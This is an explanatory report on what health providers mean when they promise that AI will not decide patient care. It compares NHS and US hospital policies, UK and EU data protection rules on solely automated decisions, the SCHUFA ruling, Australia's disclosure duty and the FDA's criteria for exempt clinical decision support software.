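# Health systems that rule out automated decisions about patient care: what the commitment means and how it differs from decision support

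## What health providers promise about automated decisions

Many hospitals and health services say that software will not decide patients' care. The usual wording is that software alone will not make these decisions. Some publish this commitment on a web page about privacy or artificial intelligence (AI), and others include it in a policy for their staff. Many of these organisations also use AI to analyse scans, write up consultations and identify patients at risk.

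The commitment depends on the difference between automated decisions and decision support. An automated decision is one made about a person without meaningful human involvement, meaning that no trained person with the power to change the outcome considered the case before the outcome took effect. Decision support software gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous tool is software permitted to produce a clinical result or action that takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. UK and EU data protection law has its own test for a "solely automated" decision.

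Health providers' promises about automated decisions vary, so a hospital can keep its promise as worded while running a system that would break a neighbouring hospital's promise.

### The AI now in hospitals

Radiology took up AI early. AI tools analyse X-rays, mammograms and brain scans and mark what looks abnormal, and some now also draft the report. According to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, who heads emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, used to finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds. In 2024, Northwestern brought in software that drafts the reports, and he now checks and corrects a draft in about 45 seconds.

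Risk scores use a patient's records or tests to estimate how likely a problem is, such as deterioration on the ward or an undiagnosed heart condition. Tools that search for patients at risk can create work as well as save it. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, staff built one that reviews a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions so that the hospital can call patients in. Its chief digital officer, Luis Taveras, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* that the team is too small for the volume of findings.

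Note-writing tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, capture the conversation in a consultation and draft the clinical note and any letters. Message-drafting tools prepare replies to patients who write through a hospital's online portal. In both cases, the clinician should read and correct the draft before filing or sending it.

AI agents carry out a series of steps instead of returning a single answer. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses them to remind patients to collect their medicines after discharge and to monitor blood pressure readings taken at home. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents*, Emory's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, explained that the agent passes the case to a person when a reading leaves the safe range. According to a speaker cited by the American Medical Association, an agent that contacts patients due for a colonoscopy reduced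 no-shows and cancellations by 40% within 30 days.

Some systems can now prepare orders for tests or treatment, and Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for sorting them:

- A0, informational support.
- A1, advice to a clinician.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the software prepares an order and a clinician must authorise it for that patient before it goes out.
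- A3, bounded delegated action: the software acts within set limits and nobody authorises the individual case.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management.

Decision support covers levels A0 and A1, and autonomous tools are A3 or A4. At A2 a clinician still decides, though their part can be as little as a click. Liu and Liu classify tasks within a workflow rather than products, so the same program can be decision support in one clinic and an autonomous tool in another. Their scheme is a proposal, and they leave it to independent evaluation to test whether assessors would agree on the levels.

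### The wordings

Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, in the English Midlands, makes three promises on its patient page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and your health care*. It tells patients that a suitably qualified professional always reviews information that AI produces and that "decisions about your care are never made by AI alone." It also says that a qualified professional remains responsible for all clinical decisions.

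Nottinghamshire Healthcare, another NHS trust, makes a shorter commitment that goes further. On its privacy page, *About your information*, the trust tells patients that it does not use their information to make automated decisions about them or for profiling. The page does not mention AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the national body NHS England addresses patients, healthcare workers and information governance staff separately. It tells patients that AI can help a professional reach a decision, that "Decisions will not be made by the AI system", and that the final decision on treatment is the patient's own. It tells healthcare workers to use their professional judgement and reach the final decision in consultation with the patient. For information governance staff, who look after the lawful use of records, it describes AI in care as "augmented" decision-making, in which the professional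 considers the AI output and makes the final decision.

One passage gives the final decision to the patient and another gives it to the professional, probably because of loose drafting. The difference in tense matters more. The promise to patients is a flat "will not", while the specialists' guidance says that organisations "currently" use AI for augmented decision-making, and that anyone who later introduces automated decisions with serious effects must always offer a human decision-maker as an alternative. The specialists' guidance also says that human review must be "substantial and not just a token gesture", which NHS England ties to Article 22 of the UK GDPR, since replaced by Parliament. NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for patients and service users* still contained the promise to patients, word for word, when it was last edited on 11 May 2026.

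American health systems more often set out their position in policies for staff. University Health, the public hospital system in San Antonio, adopted its first AI policy after a new Texas law on AI in health records took effect in September 2025. According to the San Antonio Report, a local news outlet, the system will use AI only to augment its staff's clinical decisions, not to replace them. At Mount Sinai in New York, the *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) instead requires that users "have the ability to override any decisions made by AI Tools".

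Two policies in force since June 2026 are more detailed. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which also covers Nebraska Medicine's hospitals, bars AI from making the final decision in place of a clinician and requires staff to review its output before acting on it. Harris Health's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which the Houston system revised in June 2026, bans "relying solely on AI for critical decision-making without human oversight" and requires staff to verify AI output before they base a decision on it, act on it or share it.

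*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Setting* (2025), a policy from UW Medicine in Seattle, does not rule out automating clinical care. It requires internal review of proposals to use AI that affects or automates clinical care "with or without human validation of output," unless the health system has already approved that use. Reviewers may approve a proposal if suitable controls reduce the risks.

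### Five different claims

The providers make five claims in these texts: there are no automated decisions, AI never decides alone, a person reviews every output, a person can override the software, and a clinician remains responsible. The table shows which claims each provider makes.

| Provider | Kind of text | No automated decisions | Never AI alone | Every output reviewed | Human can override | Clinician responsible |
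|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire Healthcare | Privacy information | Yes, and no profiling | | | | |
| Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust | Patient information | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| NHS England | National guidance | | Yes | Only "if required" | | |
| University Health (San Antonio Report) | Staff policy, in paraphrase | | Roughly | | | |
| University of Nebraska Medical Center | Staff policy | | Yes | Before staff act | | Yes |
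| Harris Health | Staff policy | | "Critical" decisions | Before staff use it | | |
| Mount Sinai | Staff policy | | | Records, and "some cases" | Yes | |
| UW Medicine | Staff policy | | | | | |

The claim to make no automated decisions has the widest reach because it is not limited to AI. A provider that makes it cannot run a booking system that automatically discharges anyone who misses two appointments, even though the system only applies a fixed rule, because it decides something about a patient without anyone looking at the case. Nottinghamshire Healthcare also rules out profiling, which is stricter. In data protection law, profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, including their health. If a nurse reads a computed readmission risk and then makes up her own mind, the decision is human, but calculating the risk still breaks the commitment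 not to profile. Taken literally, that commitment rules out much ordinary decision support. The trust may not intend this, since the sentence appears under a heading about data protection rights and may not have been written with clinical risk scores in mind.

"Never AI alone" requires a person to take part in any decision that uses AI, but doesn't specify how large that part must be. It covers only what the provider counts as AI, and definitions vary. A fixed rule is not AI on most definitions, so the promise allows the two-missed-appointments rule, although that rule breaks the broader claim to rule out automated decisions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center excludes rule-based systems from its definition but includes automation that makes decisions or acts autonomously. Mount Sinai defines an AI tool as one that "can independently change its own analytical methods". On a strict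 reading, that would exclude a diagnostic model that its developer has frozen, yet the policy gives diagnostic tools and risk models as examples of AI.

Other qualifiers also narrow the claim. Harris Health's ban covers only "critical" decisions, a term it does not define. San Antonio's phrase "augment, not replace" could mean that a clinician decides each case, or only that the hospital will keep employing clinicians to make decisions. The second reading would allow a system to decide simple cases by itself and send the hard ones to doctors.

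The third claim, that every output is reviewed, is stricter than "never AI alone" in one respect, because it also covers output that makes no decision, such as a summary. If a doctor reads an AI summary and chooses a treatment without checking the summary against the record, the decision has not been left to AI alone, but nobody has reviewed the output. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust makes both promises in adjacent sentences, and under its wording that doctor would break only the promise to review every output.

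Review can also come too late. If an agent moves appointments overnight according to each patient's risk score and a nurse goes through the log at nine the next morning, a person has reviewed every output, but only after software alone decided who would wait longer. The Nebraska and Harris policies prevent this by requiring the check before anyone acts. But a low risk score usually leads to no action, so the requirement never applies, and a person is least likely to review the patients whom the software wrongly scores as safe. A promise that a professional "always" reviews the output would cover the low scores too, but it is hard to see how a hospital could keep it for a score that software recalculates for every inpatient through the day.

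Some health executives say that staff cannot check everything AI software does. Michael Pfeffer, the chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, told a conference in April 2026 that a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the software's work as it goes, is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. Becker's Hospital Review summarised him as saying that physicians increasingly trust AI and are not going to check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said on the same panel that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are not enough of them. Neither was speaking about Worcestershire, but staff time is also short outside America.

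Mount Sinai's rule on overriding applies once a tool has made a decision, and it rules out little beyond systems that staff cannot stop. For example, software could cancel follow-up scans for patients it rates as low risk, while a screen lets doctors restore any scan with one click. If no doctor opens the screen, staff can still override the software, but nobody has reviewed the cancellations. The policy requires staff to validate outputs before relying on them only "in some cases", which it does not list. Clinicians who use AI to write part of a medical record must always review the record for accuracy and completeness and sign it, but a risk score may go unreviewed.

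The claim that a clinician remains responsible puts the fewest limits on how a hospital works. Suppose a hospital lets software issue reports on normal chest X-rays, gives staff no way to intercept them, and names its head of radiology as answerable for every one. A clinician is then responsible for each report, even though nobody read it or could have stopped it, and software alone concluded that the patient needed nothing further. The claim rules out answering a complaint by blaming the software, which has some value to a patient who has been harmed. But the claim doesn't require that anyone be able to check or stop a decision before it affects the patient.

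The Nebraska policy goes further than accountability by requiring staff to review AI output before acting on it. But two clauses later, it allows the institution to adjust human oversight according to the risk of the use and the performance of the system, as long as a qualified human "remains accountable". If a tool performed well enough for the institution to drop case-by-case review, only accountability would remain, and the policy has no rule for deciding which clause prevails.

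### Policies, notices and remarks

The kind of document matters as much as the wording. A staff policy sets rules for employees and usually includes a penalty for breaking them. At Mount Sinai, an employee who does so can lose their job. But a staff policy may give patients very little they can rely on. Mount Sinai asks staff to tell patients about particular uses of AI "to the extent possible". The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives patients a right to request human review of any decision that AI influenced, which none of the other policies offers. But it requires disclosure only where AI output reaches patients without substantive changes by a clinician, so patients may not know there is a decision they could ask to have reviewed. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research and quality, says patients are often unaware that AI is used in their care.

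The two English trusts address patients directly and describe what they do now. Neither lists the AI products it uses, so readers have nothing to compare the promise with. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust does let patients opt out of AI where a suitable alternative exists, and promises that opting out will not affect their access to care or its quality.

A Texas statute supports part of the third claim. The San Antonio Report said that, in practice, a human practitioner must now review anything AI produces, including a diagnosis or a recommended treatment plan. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, is narrower. It lets a practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if the practitioner acts within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the use, and the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial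 intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use.

The duty to review applies to records. The chapter defines neither "record" nor "artificial intelligence", so it is unclear whether a risk score that appears on a screen but leaves no note would count. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, an earlier version required practitioners to review the records to make sure that the data was accurate and properly managed. A House amendment replaced this with the reference to the Medical Board's standards, which leaves the Board to decide what the review involves.

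The Texas attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a regulator can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, also requires providers to tell patients about their use of AI, as the liability insurer TMLT explains in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

Executives' remarks are not binding, but they give some idea of where policies may go next. Safdar told Becker's Hospital Review that Emory sends any use of AI that acts autonomously towards patients for additional oversight; he did not say that Emory excludes it. Deepti Pandita, the chief AI officer of UCI Health in California, said in a report by the software vendor Qventus, *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), that her organisation was already restructuring the governance it had built in 2023. She said the current version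 still has a human in the loop but a future one "may not".

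## When a decision about a patient is legally automated

Many of these commitments take their wording from data protection law. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU generalised the idea in a 1995 directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, as the trade journalist Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

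The UK kept a copy of Article 22 after it left the EU. The old UK text, still available on the law firm Fieldfisher's reference page *Article 22*, gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". That phrase probably explains why Nottinghamshire Healthcare rules out profiling alongside automated decisions, although Article 22 restricted only decisions and mentioned profiling as one way of reaching them.

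Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March, but the final version had not appeared by mid-November. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that it would come in the summer. The ICO's *Technology* page, a list of planned guidance, gives "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September but still uses the initials ICO.

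The draft guidance is the best available account of how the regulator interprets the law, but it may change. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with guidance, but Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

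The new articles apply only if software makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated.

### Is there a decision?

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), the regulator (the ICO) defines the word broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Under that definition, a risk score might be a decision before anyone acts on it.

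The ICO then excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, because they do not make a decision of their own. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A machine that rejects a card is only applying the business's decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses a person's letting history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or blocks a lease. The platform makes a decision because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person.

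Clinical software often uses thresholds of the form "refer if the value exceeds X", and whether the result is legally an automated decision depends on what the value is. Suppose a hospital's kidney specialists set the blood potassium level above which software alerts the on-call team. This is close to the payment card example, because the value is a measurement and the specialists chose the threshold. If the value is instead a model's estimate, from the whole record, of the patient's chance of deteriorating, the case is like the lettings platform. People still chose X, but the software's evaluation determines whether the patient is above or below it.

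Formulas are harder to classify. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends referring adults whose risk of needing dialysis or a transplant within five years is above 5%, as calculated from their age, sex and two kidney test results. The result is a prediction about a particular person's health, so it counts as profiling, even though the formula is published and fixed and so resembles a rule set by humans. If software sent or withheld the referral by itself, the ICO's word "evaluation" would probably cover it, though the draft gives no clinical example.

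A hospital should be wary of relying on this exclusion. It appears nowhere in Articles 22A to 22D, and it is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. The ICO says that designing a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a real person. Setting a threshold happens just as early, yet under the exclusion it is enough to make the decision a human one. In another ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the ICO treats the resulting warning as a human decision because a manager reviews the data first. If counting to a fixed number were never a decision by the system, the manager's review would make no difference.

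Under the exclusion in the ICO's draft, the booking system that discharges anyone who misses two appointments does not make a decision, because the hospital made it when it adopted the rule. A trust that uses "automated decisions" in this legal sense could therefore promise to make none and keep the booking system running. A patient who reads the promise cannot tell whether the trust means the legal sense or the everyday one.

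### Is it significant?

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant" one. The ICO lists health as one factor to consider and gives the example of "access to or allocation of medical interventions". Its examples of legal effects include refusing someone access to a public service, so turning a patient away from an NHS clinic might be significant on either ground.

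Many automated steps in a hospital fall well short of this, such as choosing when to send a reminder text. The effect of others depends on the patient. Delaying an appointment by two weeks can be a nuisance to one person and dangerous to another. The ICO says an organisation should apply the legal safeguards to all decisions of a given kind unless it is confident that it can separate the people who will be seriously affected from those who won't. To do that reliably, a hospital would need to know already which patients were at risk, and it has usually bought the software to find that out.

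A decision can be significant even if its effect on the patient is good. The UK GDPR test does not require an "adverse" effect, unlike the Act's separate test for police and other law enforcement bodies. Some hospitals may want to let software accept the clear referrals and leave every doubtful one to a consultant. On the wording of Article 22A, the software would still be making significant decisions about the patients it accepted.

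### Is it solely automated?

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO does not count a review as meaningful involvement if it comes too late to change the outcome.

Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The ICO is cautious about profiling because it is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge. So the more a clinical decision rests on a computed risk, the more a hospital has to show that its clinician's involvement was meaningful.

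Ministers can change which decisions these rules cover. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether a kind of case has meaningful human involvement, or whether a kind of decision has a similarly significant effect. A future government could declare that a consultant who approves returned referrals in batches is meaningfully involved. A hospital that already worked this way would then be making fewer automated decisions in law, though its practice had not changed.

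When AI agents carry out a chain of steps, it may be unclear where in the chain a person has to be involved. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to apply the test to the whole workflow, and warns that one human step among many automated ones may not be enough. If one agent summarises a referral letter, another scores it and a third books or refuses the appointment, a clerk who confirms the patient's date of birth halfway through has no part in the decision.

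### The stricter rule for health data

The new law relaxes the rules for most organisations. Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A lender may now use software alone to refuse a loan, but the safeguards in Article 22C require it to tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

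Hospitals gained much less, because information about health is special category data, the kinds of personal data to which the law gives extra protection. Article 22B keeps the old structure for these: a ban with exceptions. A significant decision based even partly on special category data may not be solely automated unless one of these conditions holds:

- The decision is based entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly consented to.
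- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and the use of the data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says that even a small amount of such data is enough for the rule to apply, and that inferred data can count too. A system that infers from a patient's prescriptions that she has diabetes, and treats her differently as a result, is using health data even if the inference is wrong. It is hard to think of a decision about someone's care that the rule would not cover.

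Explicit consent works badly as a way for a health service to authorise a routine automated process. The consent must be specific, informed and separate from other consents, so agreeing to treatment is not enough. Patients must receive meaningful information about the system's logic and the likely consequences. They must also be free to refuse and able to withdraw at any time, so the hospital needs a way for staff to make the decision instead of the software. The decision must rest "entirely" on data covered by the consent, so a system that also used a part of the record the patient had not agreed to would fail the condition.

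An NHS hospital can rarely rely on a contract to justify automating a decision, because NHS patients generally have no contract with the hospital that treats them. A private hospital does have a contract with its patients, but it would have to show both that automating the decision was a targeted and proportionate way of performing that contract and that there was a substantial public interest in doing so.

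Legal authority is the most promising route for a public hospital. The ICO does not require legislation that mentions automation. A statutory or common law power to do something may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to do it, and an NHS trust has statutory powers to provide care. The obstacle is the second half of the condition, which requires the substantial public interest ground in Article 9 of the UK GDPR. Health services ordinarily rely on a different Article 9 ground, which covers health or social care. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists substantial public interest separately, with its own 23 conditions in UK law, and only that ground counts for Article 22B. So a hospital may have an unquestionably valid reason to hold and read a patient's record but still have no permission to let software alone make a decision based on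 it.

The ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* describes those 23 conditions as "narrowly drawn", and for some of them an organisation must also justify not asking for explicit consent. One condition covers bodies carrying out functions that legislation gives them, which might include an NHS trust. The trust would then have to argue that having software decide, instead of a nurse or a consultant, was necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. That argument could have some chance where the waiting list is long and there are no staff to make the decision, but somebody would have to write it down and defend it for each use.

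By comparison, the commitment is less burdensome, because neither Article 22B nor the safeguards in Article 22C apply if a clinician really takes the decision. The commitment should also please patients. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

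Hospitals have the same incentive to call their software decision support, whatever happens in practice. According to the ICO, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and 10% of the largest, while many organisations classified their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that truly automated decisions are uncommon, because so many systems keep some human involvement. That inference seems generous, since the law requires the involvement to be meaningful and the organisations chose the labels themselves. In another survey in the same document, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking.

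### The EU's Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

In the EU, Article 22 still has its original wording and covers all significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In their 2017 guidelines, EU regulators read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, and said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Rijo links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

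For a hospital, this is close to the UK position, but one difference may matter. EU law accepts legal authorisation only if the authorising law itself includes measures to protect the person. The old UK text also required this, but Article 22B drops the requirement and relies on the general safeguards in Article 22C. An NHS trust can therefore use a broad power to provide care as its authorisation, where a public hospital in the EU would need a law written with automated decisions in mind.

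EU law is stricter about scores. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would not have to give her one.

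A hospital can be in the same position as the lender in SCHUFA. Suppose a company analyses heart recordings that patients make at home and sends each patient's risk score to a cardiology clinic. A member of staff there books appointments for patients who score above a certain level and writes to the rest. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company's score could itself be the automated decision, even though a person at the clinic sent every letter.

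The comparison has limits. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, which used it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Hospitals more often run bought-in software on their own patients, with the supplier acting on their instructions. The hospital then both produces and uses the score, so there is no gap of the kind that concerned the Court, and the question is again whether a clinician was meaningfully involved. The Court also did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A doctor who reads a readmission score along with the notes, and talks to the patient, relies on the score less than a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low one.

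The care a patient would have received without the software also matters. A deterioration alert on a ward adds to the care of the patients it flags, and the others still see their nurses and doctors as before, so it is a stretch to say that the score has decided anything about the unflagged patients. The situation is different when a low score replaces a check that someone would otherwise have made. If radiologists stop opening the scans that software ranks as normal, they rely entirely on the score for those patients, however carefully they read the rest.

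UK courts may have regard to SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the Court gave the judgment after the UK left the EU's legal order. They could reach a similar result by relying on the ICO's broad definition of a decision or on the requirement in Article 22A to consider profiling.

A later ruling helps patients find out how an automated decision was made. In February 2025, the Court held in case C-203/22 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the relevant authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

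Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member state governments, meeting in the Council, appear to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, found that an early Council draft seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a recital in a revised draft again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

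The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 2018 wording applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a law.

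### Australia's transparency duty

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 amends Australia's privacy principles to require organisations, from 10 December 2026, to describe certain uses of software in their privacy policies. The new duty does not restrict automated decisions or give anyone a right to a human one.

The duty applies if the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. The program must use personal information about a person, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to affect that person's rights or interests significantly. The Act's examples include decisions that affect access to a significant service or support, which seems to cover much of health care. The privacy policy must then set out the kinds of personal information the programs use, the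 kinds of decision they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially and directly.

The UK and EU articles have no counterpart to the reference to contributing, so the duty covers cases that they do not. If a program ranks referrals by urgency and a nurse decides each one with the ranking in front of her, the program has probably done something substantially and directly related to her decision, while a program that converts the letters to a standard format probably has not. Courts and the regulator have not yet settled which programs between these two examples are covered. Because the duty applies to any "computer program", it doesn't depend on what counts as AI, and there is no obvious exception for programs that follow fixed rules.

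The duty covers fewer hospitals than its wording suggests. The federal Privacy Act covers private hospitals and family doctors' practices, while state and territory laws govern most public hospitals. A privacy policy also describes only kinds of decisions, so a patient who reads it will learn that the hospital uses such software, but not whether the software played a part in her own case.

### A returned referral under the three laws

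Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with recurrent headaches to a hospital's neurology clinic. Software at the hospital reads the letter and the patient's record and scores her need for an appointment at 22 out of 100. It returns any referral that scores below 30 to the family doctor with standard advice, so hers goes back without anyone at the hospital having read the letter.

Under UK law, this is a decision because the score comes from an evaluation of the patient. People chose the threshold of 30 but not her score of 22. The decision is very likely significant, since it determines whether she gets access to a specialist. The hospital could reply that she still has a doctor, who can treat her or refer her again. That might fairly describe the situation of a patient with tension headaches, but it poorly describes that of a patient with an early brain tumour, and the hospital cannot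 tell them apart without relying on the score.

Whether the decision is solely automated depends on the role of the family doctor, the only professional in this case. Writing the letter does not count as involvement, because the ICO says that a person who only supplies the data is not involved in the decision. Referring the patient again does not count either if it starts a new request after the first has failed. But Article 22A does not require the human to work for the hospital. If the software sent the doctor a provisional result, and the doctor could insist on the appointment before the referral closed, the hospital could reasonably argue that the doctor had made the decision. In the case described, the doctor receives an outcome and has no such power.

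The hospital therefore needs an exception under Article 22B. It cannot rely on a contract, because it has none with an NHS patient. To rely on explicit consent, it would need the patient's agreement at the family doctor's surgery before the referral was sent, and people to review the referrals of those who declined. The remaining option is to rely on its legal powers and a substantial public interest. Even then, it must tell the patient about the decision and give her a way to challenge it and reach a person at the hospital. It is not clear that a message to her doctor meets these requirements, and she may believe that she is on a waiting list.

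The analysis is similar in an EU country, except that a general power to provide care would not be enough. The patient could also ask how the software had arrived at her score. If a separate company had produced the score and the hospital's staff routinely returned low-scoring letters, the company might count as having made the decision under SCHUFA.

A private hospital in Australia could return the letter without breaching the new duty if its privacy policy disclosed that software makes such decisions and what kinds of personal information the software uses.

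Small changes to the facts pull the three laws apart:

| What happens to the letter | UK | EU | Australia (private hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores it and returns it, and nobody at the hospital reads it | Automated; banned without an Article 22B exception | Automated; banned without an exception, and any authorising law must contain safeguards | Allowed; disclose as a decision software makes alone |
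| Software returns any letter that lacks a blood test result | Probably not a decision by the system, on the ICO's draft | Probably automated, if the effect is significant | Disclose, if the effect is significant |
| A nurse reads each letter and decides, with the score in view | Not automated, if her involvement is meaningful | Not automated, unless the score in effect settles the matter | Probably disclose as a decision to which software contributes |

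The EU entry for the missing blood test follows from the 2017 guidelines, which gave speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making. A speed limit is a clear case of a rule set in advance, so the guidelines are hard to reconcile with the ICO's exclusion.

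## What makes software decision support

The distinction between automated decisions and decision support comes from both data protection law, where it depends on how an organisation reached a decision about a person, and medical-device law, where it is based on what a manufacturer intends its product to do. A regulator can apply the medical-device test before any hospital has installed the software, so the result cannot depend on whether a doctor read a particular patient's notes.

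If software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and performs as claimed. This takes time and money, so many developers try to keep their products outside the definition. In the US, one way to do so is to design the software so that the clinician can still make the decision.

### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A software function must meet four criteria, all of which concern the manufacturer's intention:

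1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

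The first two criteria concern the data the software uses. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan itself does not. A single blood glucose result also counts, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. So software that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider is a device if it works from a photograph of the patient's skin, but it may be exempt if it works from the doctor's written description, even though the doctor's part in the decision is the same.

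Criterion 3 separates recommendations from directives. Software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but it fails the criterion if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated any single answer as such an output. According to the law firm Covington, this seemed to require developers to offer a list of options for every situation, even when only one was clinically appropriate.

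Under a policy in place since January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a function that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Such a function still fails Criterion 3. The FDA can reverse this decision not to enforce the rules, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. It also has not explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

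The FDA's examples show how easily a product can become subject to regulation. The FDA would not regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or also used genetic data with no established relevance, the FDA would regulate it.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

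Criterion 4 bears most directly on who makes the decision. The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians whom the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show which information about the individual patient it used and which expected information was missing. Developers do not have to disclose the whole algorithm. A summary of the general approach may be enough, and the FDA warns against overloading clinicians with detail.

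The FDA gives two examples of almost the same product, one that ranks cancer drugs for a patient and one that ranks treatments for depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then give a ranked list to a clinician who has time to consider it. The cancer software meets Criterion 4 because it identifies the full study reports, shows which studies best match the patient, and includes the drugs' warnings. The depression software omits this information, so it fails the criterion and is a device.

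The software would meet the statute's criterion even if a doctor never opened any of the cancer studies, because the criterion depends on whether the manufacturer intends to enable independent review, not on how often review happens. A hospital therefore can't infer from a product's exemption that its own doctors are checking the recommendations.

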